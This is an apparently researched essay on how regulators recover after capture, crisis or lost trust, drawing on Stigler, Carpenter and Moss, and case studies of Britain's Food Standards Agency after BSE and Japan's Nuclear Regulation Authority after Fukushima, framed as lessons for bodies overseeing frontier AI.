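# How oversight institutions recover after capture, crisis or loss of public trust, and what this means for bodies that oversee frontier AI

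## What capture, trust and recovery mean, and how recovery can be measured

An oversight body is an organisation that checks the conduct of others on the public's behalf, such as a food inspectorate, nuclear regulator, bank supervisor, medicines agency or election authority. People rely on these bodies because hardly anyone can test a reactor, a drug or a vote count alone. After a serious failure, some bodies recover, some recover and later fail again in the same way (a relapse), and some never recover. The bodies that check frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have short histories, so most of the evidence about recovery has to come from older fields.

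### Capture, crisis and loss of trust

An oversight body is captured when pressure, incentives, information or a shared outlook steer it away from the public interest and towards the interests of those it oversees. A crisis is a sudden, visible failure to prevent the kind of harm the body exists to prevent. The body loses trust when people become less willing to rely on it. Each of these can happen without the others, though commentators often conflate them.

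The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to American air routes, is a standard example of alleged capture without a crisis. The economist George Stigler pointed out in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that the board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Any harm this did to passengers and would-be competitors drew little attention.

The Minerals Management Service, which regulated American offshore drilling, was clearly in crisis in 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, but whether the industry had captured it is open to argument. Many observers concluded at once that it had. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* (Moss and Carpenter, 2014) summarises research by Christopher Carrigan that complicates this conclusion. The industry did press the agency, but so did voters and elected legislators, who had given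 it aims that were hard to reconcile.

An institution can also lose trust without doing anything wrong. An election authority may count every vote correctly and still lose the confidence of people whose candidate lost. *Repairing Trust in Public Sector Agencies* (Gillespie and Daly, 2025) describes how blameless food companies had to work to show the public that they were innocent during the British horsemeat scandal. Gillespie and Daly expect innocent public agencies to face the same problem when a neighbouring agency fails.

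### How capture works

The modern theory of capture starts with Stigler's article, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and has it designed for its own benefit. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: money, barriers against new rivals, measures that hold back substitutes or help complementary products, and fixed prices. Barriers are often worth more to an industry than cash. By Stigler's figures, quotas on imported oil cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year, although the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive. He argued that the refiners preferred quotas because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer.

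Stigler argued that voters put up with this because a compact group of producers can organise more easily than a scattered mass of consumers, an idea ProMarket (2021) traces to the economist Mancur Olson. Each producer has a lot at stake, while each consumer loses only a little, and finding out about the policy may take more effort than the loss is worth. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries gains ten determined opponents, and can't expect to win office on the combined votes of people who mildly dislike each favour.

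Stigler's own evidence was suggestive rather than strong. He looked at American states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways wanted to hold back a new competitor. Limits were higher where farms owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where railway hauls were long enough that trucks posed little threat. These factors explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. He admitted that a second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbering and dentistry, gave weaker results. More than half of the effects it estimated were statistically insignificant.

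Stigler thought it useless to preach to commissioners or to the people who appoint them. He argued that a commission would behave differently only if its political support changed and its members' rewards no longer depended on their services to the industry. If he was right, a government that replaces an agency's leaders after a scandal but does not change the incentives of the job should expect the agency to be captured again.

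Later scholars doubted Stigler's reasoning from effects to causes. Almost any regulation benefits somebody, so a researcher can find winners and then claim that they captured the regulator. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard of proof. Anyone who alleges capture should first offer an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong, and then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. The last and hardest step, since motive alone is not enough, is to show that the industry acted deliberately to bring about the shift, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

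The standard is hard to meet. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the American broadcast band, and historians long treated this as a favour to established stations. David Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the record for the same volume and found essentially no evidence of improper influence. Every major interest group, from listeners to radio manufacturers, had supported the decision. Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board the American case closest to meeting their standard, but even it does not clearly meet the last point.

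Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring intent will miss some real capture. The wider definition given above includes an agency that drifts towards the industry's view without anyone planning it. That definition is more useful for designing safeguards, because unintended drift also does damage. The stricter test is the right one to apply before accusing a particular company or official.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the value of regulation but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture the public would do better to abolish the regulation or replace the whole regime. Moss and Carpenter put this as a simple inequality. Let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its costs, *C* the loss that capture causes, and *η* the smallest net benefit that would make the policy worth having.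 Capture is strong when

*B* − *K* − *C* < *η*

and weak when *C* is too small to push the policy below that line. Suppose a safety regime yields benefits of 100 and costs 60, and any positive net benefit is worth having. Capture that destroys 30 units of value is serious but weak, and the sensible response is repair. Capture that destroys 50 is strong. In practice nobody can measure these quantities with much precision, so the inequality clarifies the argument more than it settles cases. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare and that weak capture is common, perhaps universal.

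They add that capture has changed since Stigler, who worried about industries using regulation to keep rivals out. They think corrosive capture, their term for firms getting rules softened or enforcement relaxed, is now more common. This is usually the main danger for a safety regulator.

Neither form requires bribery. The information an agency receives can be enough to distort its judgement. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wendy Wagner (2010) argues that American administrative law encourages participants to send agencies too much material. Agencies must consider what they receive, nothing filters it, and only well-informed insiders can follow the result. Moss and Carpenter, drawing on work by Nolan McCarty, note that in a technically complex field a regulator may have to rely on companies for specialised knowledge. Its decisions may then lean towards industry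 even when its staff are honestly pursuing the public interest. Such regulation can still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. Dependence on company data is therefore a weakness to watch, but it does not prove capture.

Shared outlook is even harder to identify. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, by the law professor James Kwak (2014), argues that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social networks. Experiments in psychology and economics support the general tendencies. For example, participants give more money to members of their own group even when researchers assign the groups on trivial grounds. The revolving door, the movement of staff between an oversight body and the organisations it oversees, makes it easier for regulators to see people in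 the industry as members of their own group. Between 2009 and the middle of 2010, 148 former employees of American financial regulators registered as lobbyists. Kwak also describes a bank executive who met officials from a new consumer agency and introduced himself to a man he took for one of them. The man replied, "No, I'm one of you," although he worked for the bank's existing regulator.

Kwak concedes that it will usually be impossible to prove that a shared outlook decided a policy, because there are always several explanations for why someone holds a belief. He defends the idea on practical grounds, since a government that guards only against bribes and job offers leaves the other channels of influence open.

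### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust here means a willingness to rely on a body that people cannot check themselves. Management researchers usually trace it to the beliefs that the body can do its job reliably (ability), that it cares about the people affected (goodwill, which the research literature calls benevolence), and that it keeps to principles such as honesty and fairness (integrity). A body can have one of these qualities and lack another. For example, an agency that has excellent laboratories but hides awkward results has plenty of ability and little integrity.

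Trustworthiness is whether the body deserves to be relied on. The public can trust a body that does not deserve it, so public confidence is a poor guide to whether a body has been captured. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. He wrote that the commission "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads", though its supervision was almost entirely nominal. Carpenter and Moss caution that the letter records one interested man's opinion and prediction, and does not prove that the commission served the railways. But it does describe how a weak regulator could be useful to an industry because the public believed in it. In such a case, a loss of trust would be an improvement. *Repairing trust in organizations and institutions* (Bachmann,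 Gillespie and Priem, 2015) makes the general point that distrust can be rational when conduct is untrustworthy.

The opposite mismatch, a reformed body that people still distrust, has several causes. Good performance is fairly convincing evidence of competence, because incompetent people can't easily produce it, but an honest act is weaker evidence of honesty, because dishonest people also act honestly when it suits them. Gillespie and Dietz, in *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure* (2009), infer that trust takes longer to recover after failures of integrity and goodwill than after failures of ability. Gillespie and Daly report that distrust of a government also spreads to its agencies, and that polarisation makes this distrust self-reinforcing. Reform can even lower trust for a while because, as Bachmann and colleagues observe, an inquiry may uncover wrongdoing on a larger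 scale than anyone had suspected.

### How organisations repair trust

Gillespie and Dietz set out four stages of repair. The first is the immediate response, in which leaders acknowledge the failure, express regret, announce an investigation and stop any known cause that is still doing harm. The second is diagnosis, which should look beyond the individuals nearest to the failure. It should be quick enough to prevent rumours but not so rushed that the account is wrong. In the third stage, the organisation apologises where it was at fault, offers reparations and changes the arrangements that led to the failure. The last stage is evaluation, in which the organisation checks whether the changes work and acts on the findings. They regard this stage as helpful but not essential.

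Two mechanisms operate in all four stages. "Distrust regulation" means constraints, such as new rules, monitoring and sanctions, that make a repeat less likely. "Trustworthiness demonstration" means conduct that shows ability, goodwill and integrity again. Gillespie and Dietz predict that demonstration works better after a failure of ability, and constraint after a failure of integrity or goodwill. For oversight bodies, this suggests that an agency that missed a danger through poor science might regain trust by doing good science in public, whereas a captured agency would need rules that limit what it can do. They also argue that an organisation's signals must be consistent. A new code of ethics achieves little if managers keep rewarding the old behaviour.

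The model is a limited guide for public regulators because it concerns employees' trust in their own organisation, and its predictions are propositions for later researchers to test. Gillespie and Daly adapted this line of work to public agencies, which face closer scrutiny and often serve people who cannot go elsewhere. They propose five overlapping practices.

| Practice | What the agency does | What the evidence suggests |
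|---|---|---|
| Initial response | Acknowledges the failure, shows concern, acts to prevent further harm | Silence does not repair trust in experiments |
| Investigation and discovery | Establishes what happened, why, and who was responsible | Adequate explanations help; in a meta-analysis, employees who received one were 43% less likely to retaliate |
| Making amends | Apologises, compensates, accepts punishment | Apologies work better after failures of competence than of integrity, and better alongside substantive action |
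| Rehabilitation and reform | Changes rules, incentives, culture and leaders | Replacing implicated leaders goes with faster repair; reforms an organisation adopts voluntarily persuade more than imposed ones |
| Transparency | Publishes results, submits to audit, seeks endorsement from trusted outsiders | Case studies are favourable; one set of experiments on government found little or even negative effect |

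Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, an automated system that unlawfully raised debts against thousands of welfare recipients, shows how the first practice can go wrong. Senior politicians and officials dismissed early warnings as politically motivated and defended the scheme until an inquiry found it illegal. The eventual settlement was A$1.8 billion, and by then the years of denial had become a further grievance.

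Most of the research behind the five practices concerns relations between two individuals and short-term verbal tactics such as apologies. Gillespie and Daly acknowledge this and call for more work on long-term reform. In *Regulation and Trust* (2026), Rangoni, Levi-Faur and Verhoest criticize scholars of trust in regulation who use different words for similar things and talk past one another. Rangoni's separate study of European finance, described in the University of York's *Rebuilding Regulatory Trust, but How?* (2026), is an early attempt to test a model of trust repair on regulators.

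A deeper problem with using either model as an account of recovery is that both are mainly about what people believe. An agency could follow all five practices, regain its reputation and still be bad at its job.

### Four measures of recovery

Recovery therefore has to mean improving on the condition that produced the failure, not just regaining the old reputation. It has four parts: performance, independence, trust and durability. A body can do well on one and badly on another.

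Performance is how well the body does its work. Some measures track outcomes, such as accidents, disease outbreaks or bank collapses, and others track the work itself, such as inspections completed, errors that outside auditors find, and the time between a warning and a response. Outcomes matter more, but disasters are rare, so a period without them is weak evidence that a body has improved. If major failures happen at random, once in twenty years on average, a body that has changed nothing still has about a 60 per cent chance of going ten years without one. Counts of violations are also hard to interpret, because a rise may mean that companies are behaving worse or that inspectors have become better at catching violations.

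Independence is the body's freedom to decide against those it oversees, and against politicians who intervene for them. Laws on appointments, dismissal and funding are easy to compare, but they show only what is supposed to happen. The body's behaviour is better evidence, including whether its leaders rule against large companies as well as small ones, how often managers overrule their own specialists in a company's favour, and where senior staff go when they leave. None of these is conclusive on its own, for the reasons Carpenter and Moss give.

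The best data on trust come from surveying the public with the same question before the failure, after it and again some years later. The results need a benchmark, because an agency trusted by 50 per cent of people may be normal. Gillespie and Daly cite figures showing that, on average, only 49 per cent of people in the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, trust their civil service. Averages can also hide a partisan split. In elections, the difference in trust between supporters of the winning and losing sides, called the winner–loser gap, may be more informative than the overall figure. Where there are no surveys, researchers can look at behaviour instead, such as whether shoppers return to a product or whether foreign regulators accept the body's certificates.

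Durability is whether the gains survive the next crisis or change of government. The evidence is how the other measures change over time, and what happens to budgets, staffing and legal powers after public attention has moved on. Nobody can yet know whether a reform only two years old will last, even if it is excellent.

### Eight design features

Governments that rebuild an oversight body tend to use the same tools, and eight recur often enough to test. The theories above offer a plausible reason for using each tool, but that it works is a hypothesis.

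- Outside inquiry: after a failure, people who neither work for the body nor answer to it establish the causes and publish them. This should make the diagnosis more accurate and easier to believe.
- Separation from promotion: the body that polices an industry has no duty to help it grow, so its staff do not have to trade safety against sales.
- Protected leadership: leaders serve fixed terms, and politicians can dismiss them only for stated causes, so that an unwelcome decision does not cost them their posts.
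- Protected funding: neither the overseen companies nor politicians can punish the body by cutting its income. One common device is a levy, a compulsory charge on overseen firms, though a regulator that competes for fee-paying firms may be tempted to go easy on them.
- Own expertise: the body employs enough specialists to test a company's claims itself. This is the natural defence against capture through information.
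- Openness: the body publishes its decisions, the evidence for them and its contacts with industry, so that outsiders can spot mistakes and favours.
- Powers that are used: the body can halt an activity, impose fines or withdraw a licence, and has a record of doing so.
- Scheduled outside review: independent reviewers examine the body at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has gone wrong. An inquiry waits for a failure; a review might catch the slow decline that precedes one.

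### The choice of cases

The test uses seven groups of cases: food, nuclear power, finance, stockbroking, medicines, aviation and elections. Each includes a serious public failure or a collapse of confidence, an attempt at repair, and a record detailed enough to judge recovery on at least some of the four measures. The groups differ in how quickly harm becomes visible and in who pays for oversight, so a pattern found across them is less likely to be peculiar to one industry.

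The cases have to include bodies that did not recover. If every reform, successful or not, began with an outside inquiry, the inquiry would not by itself explain why some succeeded. Relapses matter too. A study that stopped after five years would count an agency as a success even if it failed again after fifteen, and the features that agency lacked, or had and lost, are among the best clues to what makes recovery last.

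Even so, this kind of comparison can support only modest conclusions. Eight features that are each present or absent can combine in 256 ways, and there are far fewer cases. Governments usually introduce several reforms at once, so it is hard to tell which one produced the result. The worst scandals also tend to bring the most sweeping reforms, which can make a useful reform look ineffective because the body that received it started from a lower point. Finally, famous failures are well documented, while an agency that noticed its own decline and corrected it early may have left almost no record.

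## British food regulation after mad cow disease

The British government lost much of the public's trust on food safety in the 1990s, and in 2000 it opened the Food Standards Agency to win that trust back. Researchers have surveyed opinion of the agency ever since, so we can see how people viewed it after public attention moved on.

### One ministry for farming and food safety

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease of cattle. British vets identified it in 1986. It spread through feed containing the remains of infected cattle, and at first nobody knew whether people could catch it from beef.

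The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food led the response to mad cow disease. It was the farming industry's sponsor in government and was also in charge of food standards, chemical safety and labelling, while the Department of Health led on hygiene, microbes and nutrition. The University of Reading's *Proposed UK Food Standards Agency* describes how the farm ministry's agencies also assessed pesticides and veterinary medicines, and how its Meat Hygiene Service inspected slaughterhouses from 1995. Ministers who wanted British beef to sell were therefore also responsible for warning people if it was dangerous. Japan's government created the same conflict in its oversight of nuclear power.

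The government banned the suspect feed in 1988 and barred the riskiest cattle offal from human food in 1989, but ministers publicly insisted that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that scientists had found ten cases of a new form of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in humans, and that the most likely cause was exposure to BSE. The European Union banned exports of British beef a week later. The new disease eventually killed 178 people in Britain.

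### Two diagnoses

In March 1997 the Labour Party, then in opposition, asked the nutrition scientist Philip James to design a food agency. He finished on 30 April, the day before Labour won the general election. James found that officials made decisions in secret, and that the public believed political and industrial interests shaped them at the expense of health. He also found that the system was fragmented and that vets and medical experts failed to coordinate. He argued from experience in Britain and abroad that educating consumers does not reduce their distrust unless the structure of regulation also changes.

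James was careful to write about what people perceived. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, was more direct. Its response to his proposals listed unresolved conflicts of interest inside the farm ministry among the causes of the problem. James thought a new agency should aim to restore confidence within three years, but he expected that actually reducing foodborne illness would take longer. Times Higher Education reported in 1997 that even keen supporters of the agency expected rebuilding confidence to take decades.

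The new government also set up a public inquiry into BSE under a senior judge, Lord Phillips, which took 30 months and filled 16 volumes. Unlike James, the inquiry did not find that the ministry had a policy of favouring farmers at consumers' expense. The Irish Times' *Ministers, civil servants misled public on dangers* reports its conclusion that the government had not lied about BSE. The government had believed the risk to people was remote, and it was so preoccupied with preventing alarm that it kept reassuring the public without explaining that BSE might pass to humans. The inquiry called this campaign of reassurance a mistake, and according to a summary by the Health Foundation, a British health charity, it left the public feeling betrayed.

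On this evidence, BSE would not meet Carpenter and Moss's proposed test for capture, because the inquiry found no intent to serve the industry. A shared outlook is a better explanation. The Independent quoted the inquiry's finding that officials felt "in their heart of hearts" that human deaths would never happen, even though many could see objectively that the risk existed. This affects the choice of remedy, because taking food safety away from the farm ministry removes a conflict of interest, but health officials can be just as afraid of causing a panic. To address that fear, Phillips recommended that governments accept that uncertainty can justify action, and that advisory committees stop softening their risk assessments to avoid alarming people.

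The inquiry reported in October 2000, about six months after the Food Standards Agency opened, so the agency's designers had relied mainly on the earlier, quicker diagnosis. In 2001 Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, one of the inquiry's three members, complained that officials handling an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease had overlooked the inquiry's lessons. Just Food reported that he told a science festival the inquiry's work was in danger of becoming a "£26m doorstop".

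### The design of the Food Standards Agency

In the Food Standards Act 1999, Parliament made the agency's main aim to protect public health from risks in food and to protect consumers' other interests in food. The Act gave it no duty to help farmers or food companies sell more, which removed the conflict of interest. James had proposed a governing commission of about ten people, including some with a background in the industry for their knowledge, but with public and consumer interests in the majority.

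The agency is a non-ministerial department, run by a board instead of a minister, and it answers to Parliament through health ministers. The agriculture minister could no longer decide what the public heard about the safety of beef. The agency also took over food safety work from both old departments, which was meant to end the fragmentation, although local authorities still enforce most food law.

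The Act also allows the agency to publish the advice it gives to ministers. Ministers can still reject that advice, but they can't easily do so in private, or tell the public that a risk is negligible when their advisers have told them it is uncertain. For example, after a teenager, Natasha Ednan-Laperouse, died from an allergic reaction to sesame in an unlabelled baguette, the agency's board recommended full ingredient labels on food that shops pack on the premises. The government agreed, and the rule took effect in 2021.

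Finally, the board has met in public from the start to counter secrecy, a practice the Food Standards Agency's *Our history* describes as "ground-breaking for its time". In a passage quoted in Farmers Weekly's *NFU offers qualified welcome for plough to plate agency*, James argued that the independence of the agency's advice, and ultimately its credibility, would depend on an open process. Observers can see how the board responds to its own experts and notice if it weakens their advice. Members can still settle matters before an open meeting, but they must give reasons for their decisions.

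The agency therefore had several of the eight design features, including an outside inquiry behind it, a clean separation from industry promotion, its own scientific staff and an unusual degree of openness. Its leadership and funding were less protected, because ministers appoint the board and James's plan made health ministers responsible for the agency's money.

### Trust in the agency

Nobody can measure how far trust rose from its low point, because no survey measured trust in the agency before it existed, and James referred only in general terms to "many national surveys" in which people had lost confidence in British food. The agency has also changed its surveys several times, so the figures since 2000 are not a continuous series.

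| Period | Survey method | Share trusting the agency |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2007 | Annual, face to face; trust means 5 to 7 on a seven-point scale | About 60% in the last three rounds |
| From autumn 2008 | Quarterly, face to face; same scale, stronger wording at the top | About 50% |
| November 2019 | Twice a year, face to face; people who had heard of the agency | 73%, up seven points in six months |
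| 2020–2025 | Invitation by post, answers online or on paper; people who know something about the agency | 75% in 2020, 69% in mid-2023, 79% in mid-2025 |
| April–June 2026 | Online panel; people who know something about the agency | 60–64% |

The apparent fall in trust of about ten points in 2008 is almost certainly an artefact. Bryson and Purdon (2010), in *Quarterly Public Attitudes Tracker*, attributed it mainly to a change, perhaps accidental, in the top of the scale from "an organisation I trust" to "an organisation I trust completely". They also doubted that people who scored the agency at 4, the midpoint, really lacked trust in it. The published figures did not count a 4 as trust, but 36 per cent of people who were "fairly confident" in the agency gave it that score.

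The 2019 figure, from the Food Standards Agency's *Public Attitudes Tracker* (2020), covers everyone who had heard of the agency, whereas the later surveys asked only people who knew at least a little about what it does. *Food and You 2 Annual Report* (Shillitoe, Clifford and Jenkins, 2026) puts that group at 58 per cent of adults in 2025, so the 79 per cent of them who trusted the agency amount to about 46 per cent of all adults. The survey did not ask the other 42 per cent of adults whether they trusted the agency, so they did not necessarily distrust it.

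The survey method also makes a large difference to measured trust. In December 2024 the online panel put trust at 57 per cent, while the concurrent postal survey put it at 78 per cent. Only changes within a single series mean much, so the latest panel figures, in the Food Standards Agency's *Consumer Insights Tracker* (2026), are not evidence of a fall since 2025. Distrust has stayed at 1 or 2 per cent in every round of the postal survey, which is probably the most reassuring figure for the agency.

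### Confidence in food

Trust in the agency is different from confidence in food, since a shopper may think well of the regulator and still avoid takeaways. Early surveys measured concern. According to Just Food, 71 per cent of people were concerned about food safety in 2000 and 68 per cent in 2002. Since 2020 the postal survey has measured confidence instead, with separate questions about the food people buy and the whole supply chain.

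| Fieldwork | Trust the agency | Confident the food they buy is safe | Confident in the supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2022–Jan 2023 | 78% | 93% | 76% |
| Apr–Jul 2023 | 69% | 88% | 68% |
| Oct 2023–Jan 2024 | 72% | 90% | 72% |
| Apr–Jul 2024 | 69% | 89% | 69% |
| Oct 2024–Feb 2025 | 78% | 94% | 77% |
| May–Aug 2025 | 79% | 94% | 77% |

The survey became annual in 2025 and moved some questions online. The Food Standards Agency's *Food and You 2* (2026) estimates that this typically shifted the affected figures by one or two percentage points, too little to explain the swings in the table.

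### The fall in trust in 2023

Trust in the Food Standards Agency (FSA) dropped by nine points between late 2022 and mid-2023, the first notable fall since the postal survey began. The agency had the polling company Ipsos investigate. The resulting study, *Understanding Consumer Trust in the FSA and Food System*, published in 2025, does not settle on a cause. It notes that the fall coincided with a general decline in trust in British government and extensive news coverage of untrustworthy conduct within it. Nearly all of the fall was matched by a rise in the share of people who neither trusted nor distrusted the agency, from 19 to 27 per cent. Trust fell especially far among groups including people with food allergies and intolerances, but in statistical models, social and demographic differences alone could not explain how much people trusted the agency. The study infers that other influences,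 which the survey may not have measured, probably mattered more.

National politics probably explains part of the fall in trust. That would agree with Gillespie and Daly's point that distrust of a government spreads to its agencies. It also fits later figures, as trust in the agency was still at 69 per cent in the weeks before the general election of July 2024 and had risen to 78 per cent in the first survey after the change of government. But this evidence rests on timing, since the survey did not link each person's view of the government to their view of the agency. While trust in the agency was falling, confidence that restaurants keep food safe also fell, from 82 to 73 per cent, and confidence in takeaways fell from 62 to 54 per cent, though people had no obvious reason to blame restaurants for the conduct of ministers. Food prices were rising at their fastest rate in decades, which may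 have lowered people's opinion of everything to do with food.

### The loss of duties and the horsemeat scandal

James had wanted the agency to cover nutrition, and it did for ten years. It led the early work on "traffic light" labels, which mark food red, amber or green for fat, sugar and salt. In 2010 a new government moved nutrition policy in England to the Department of Health, and the Welsh Government took it over in Wales. General food labelling in England, apart from safety matters, went to the farm ministry's successor. Large manufacturers had opposed the traffic lights, but the sequence of events alone does not prove that the transfer was a favour to them. It does show that ministers could take away a substantial part of the agency's work without abolishing the agency or changing its formal independence.

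The consequences became clearer in January 2013, when Irish food inspectors found horsemeat in products labelled as beef, and companies recalled millions of products across Europe. The British agency had not discovered the fraud. The 2010 split had partly brought back the fragmentation that James had diagnosed, and the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, found that the split had left people confused about who was responsible for what.

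Public alarm over horsemeat was sharp but brief. In a survey by the consumer group Which?, 49 per cent of people said the scandal had changed their shopping habits. But when the agency's researchers asked people to name any food issues that worried them, only 5 per cent mentioned horsemeat, falling to 2 per cent and then 1 per cent in the next two rounds. The agency responded to the scandal by setting up a National Food Crime Unit, which now has about 80 staff. Horsemeat was a less severe test than BSE, however, because the main offence was fraud and nobody was known to have died.

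### Whether trust rose because BSE faded

The agency opened at a lucky time, when any regulator might have looked good because the epidemic was already dying away. Cases in cattle had peaked years earlier, in 1992 and 1993, and then fallen, largely because of controls that the old ministry had introduced.

The early surveys are some evidence against this as a full explanation. Between 2000 and 2002 the share of people worried about BSE fell from 61 to 45 per cent, while the share worried about food safety in general fell by only three points. If the memory of BSE had been people's main worry, the two figures should have fallen by more similar amounts. By November 2019 only 12 per cent were concerned about BSE, so fading concern about it can hardly explain the rises and falls in trust since then.

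Trust may also have recovered for reasons other than the agency's design. Bryson and Purdon point out that confidence in the agency may have grown partly because more people had heard of it, since those who hadn't tended to give neutral answers. Wales and colleagues, whose 2006 research the Food Standards Agency cites as evidence that trust can be restored, attribute some of the recovery to supermarkets' growing control over their suppliers. The end of the epidemic probably made recovery possible, and the agency probably helped, but the surveys can't show how much each contributed.

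### Verdict on the four measures

The agency's performance has probably improved, though the evidence is thin. The share of food businesses with the top hygiene rating rose from 54 per cent in 2013 to 76.8 per cent in March 2025, but these are the agency's own figures, and local authorities carry out the inspections. The agency also clearly failed to detect horsemeat being sold as beef.

The agency is much more independent of the farming industry than the old ministry was. It is less independent of ministers than of the industry, as the events of 2010 showed, and the public seems only partly convinced that it is independent of either. In 2019, just 31 per cent of people who knew of the agency described it as an independent regulator.

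Trust is high and distrust is negligible, although the size of the recovery since the 1990s is unknown. The agency has proved durable, lasting through several changes of government, a major food scandal and a sharp dip in trust, but its remit is narrower than when it started.

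## Nuclear safety in Japan after Fukushima, with American offshore drilling as a comparison

Japan's industry ministry promoted nuclear power and housed the agency that regulated it, much as Britain's farm ministry sponsored farming and oversaw beef safety. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, parliament abolished that agency and created an independent regulator by statute. The new regulator resisted the industry for years, but in 2026 the public learned that it had accepted manipulated earthquake data for a plant in one of the country's most dangerous seismic zones. The United States broke up its offshore drilling regulator at about the same time through a cabinet secretary's order, and a second order reversed much of the break-up in 2026.

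### The regulators before 2011

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off outside electricity to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and a tsunami then flooded most of its emergency power equipment. Workers could no longer pump cooling water into the reactors, the fuel melted, and escaping hydrogen exploded, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Trustworthiness of Nuclear Energy Questioned* (2021). Katsuta and Suzuki's *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima* reports that about 80,000 evacuees were still living away from their home towns at the end of 2016.

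Two bodies had shared responsibility for safety. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission in the Cabinet Office double-checked the agency's work, but this check was weaker than it seemed because both bodies had long been close to pro-nuclear organisations.

Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed an independent commission, which reported in 2012. The commission, as quoted in Kazuto Suzuki's *Creating the “shape of this country”*, called the relationship between regulators and power companies "a typical example of 'regulatory capture'". It found that they "repeatedly avoided, compromised or postponed" anything that threatened to stop the reactors. Both had assured the public that nuclear power was safe, so both stood to lose if a safety problem closed a reactor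 or activists went to court. The companies lobbied through their trade body, the Federation of Electric Power Companies. As examples, the commission cited the weakening of new guidelines on earthquake-resistant design and improper discussions about how to regulate severe accidents.

These findings come much closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof than anything in the BSE inquiry. The commission identified a public interest in stronger rules, a shift in policy away from that interest, and an organised effort by the industry to bring about the shift. It is less clear how much the lobbying achieved by itself, since the regulators had their own reasons for wanting to keep the reactors running.

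### The design of the Nuclear Regulation Authority

In June 2012 the Diet passed the law creating the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which opened that September. It is an external agency of the Ministry of the Environment, but no higher body supervises its decisions. It took over the safety work of both old regulators.

Five commissioners run the authority. The prime minister appoints them for five-year terms with the consent of both houses of the Diet, and they must declare any donations from nuclear businesses. A "no-return rule" prevents the authority's staff from transferring to government offices that promote nuclear energy. Without it, officials who expected to go back to METI would have a reason not to annoy it. Katsuta and Suzuki also describe a ban on recruiting people who have worked for a nuclear business in the previous three years.

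The authority generally holds its meetings in public. It streams its reviews of individual reactors live and posts the documents and minutes online. Shunichi Tanaka, its first chairman, feared that people would become suspicious if it talked to power companies in private.

Its most important power is over reactors that already have a licence. Under the "back-fit" system, which Japan did not have before the accident, existing plants must meet the latest standards, and a company cannot restart a reactor until the authority has approved it. The standards, which took effect in July 2013, require defences against tsunamis, equipment to prevent or contain damage to the reactor core, and investigation of geological faults that have moved in roughly the past 120,000 to 130,000 years. Companies must also build a backup control room at least 100 metres from the main building, so staff can keep the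 reactor safe after a terrorist attack.

### Refusals, delays and costs

By the end of January 2017 the authority had approved ten reactors, of which only five had restarted, and was still reviewing sixteen. The Asahi Shimbun newspaper estimated that safety work had cost the companies about $33 billion by July 2016. The companies had also decided to close six older or smaller reactors that were not worth upgrading. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and 15 had resumed operation by September 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026).

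The authority has also refused an application outright, ruling in late 2024 that the Tsuruga 2 reactor did not meet its standards. JAIF's *Keidanren Publishes Its Chairman’s Vision of Japan’s Future*, a bulletin from the industry's trade association, lists the decision among its headlines.

Some of the delay came from outside the authority. By early 2017 a court had halted two approved reactors at residents' request, and companies usually wait for local governments to agree to a restart even though the law does not require it.

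In *Japan's Nuclear Disaster and the Politics of Safety Governance*, Florentine Koppenborg argues that the authority resisted capture and regulated the industry from the top down instead. Its standards raised the companies' technical costs. Its emergency planning rules covered wider areas than before, which gave more communities a stake in each restart and encouraged lawsuits. In Koppenborg's account, the rising costs made nuclear policy harder to carry out and divided the "nuclear village", the network of companies, officials and politicians that had supported it. This is good evidence that the authority was independent, since a captured regulator would have been unlikely to impose such costs, but weaker evidence that it made plants safer, because expensive rules do not necessarily reduce risk.

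Polls are weak evidence of public trust in the authority. In surveys by an industry-related organisation, the share of people who considered nuclear power necessary fell from 49.1 per cent in 2010 to 15.7 per cent in 2011. ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026) reports that opinion is still divided, but that acceptance has grown as conflict in the Middle East has raised fuel costs. People may come to accept nuclear power because electricity is expensive, without thinking any better of the authority.

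### International peer review

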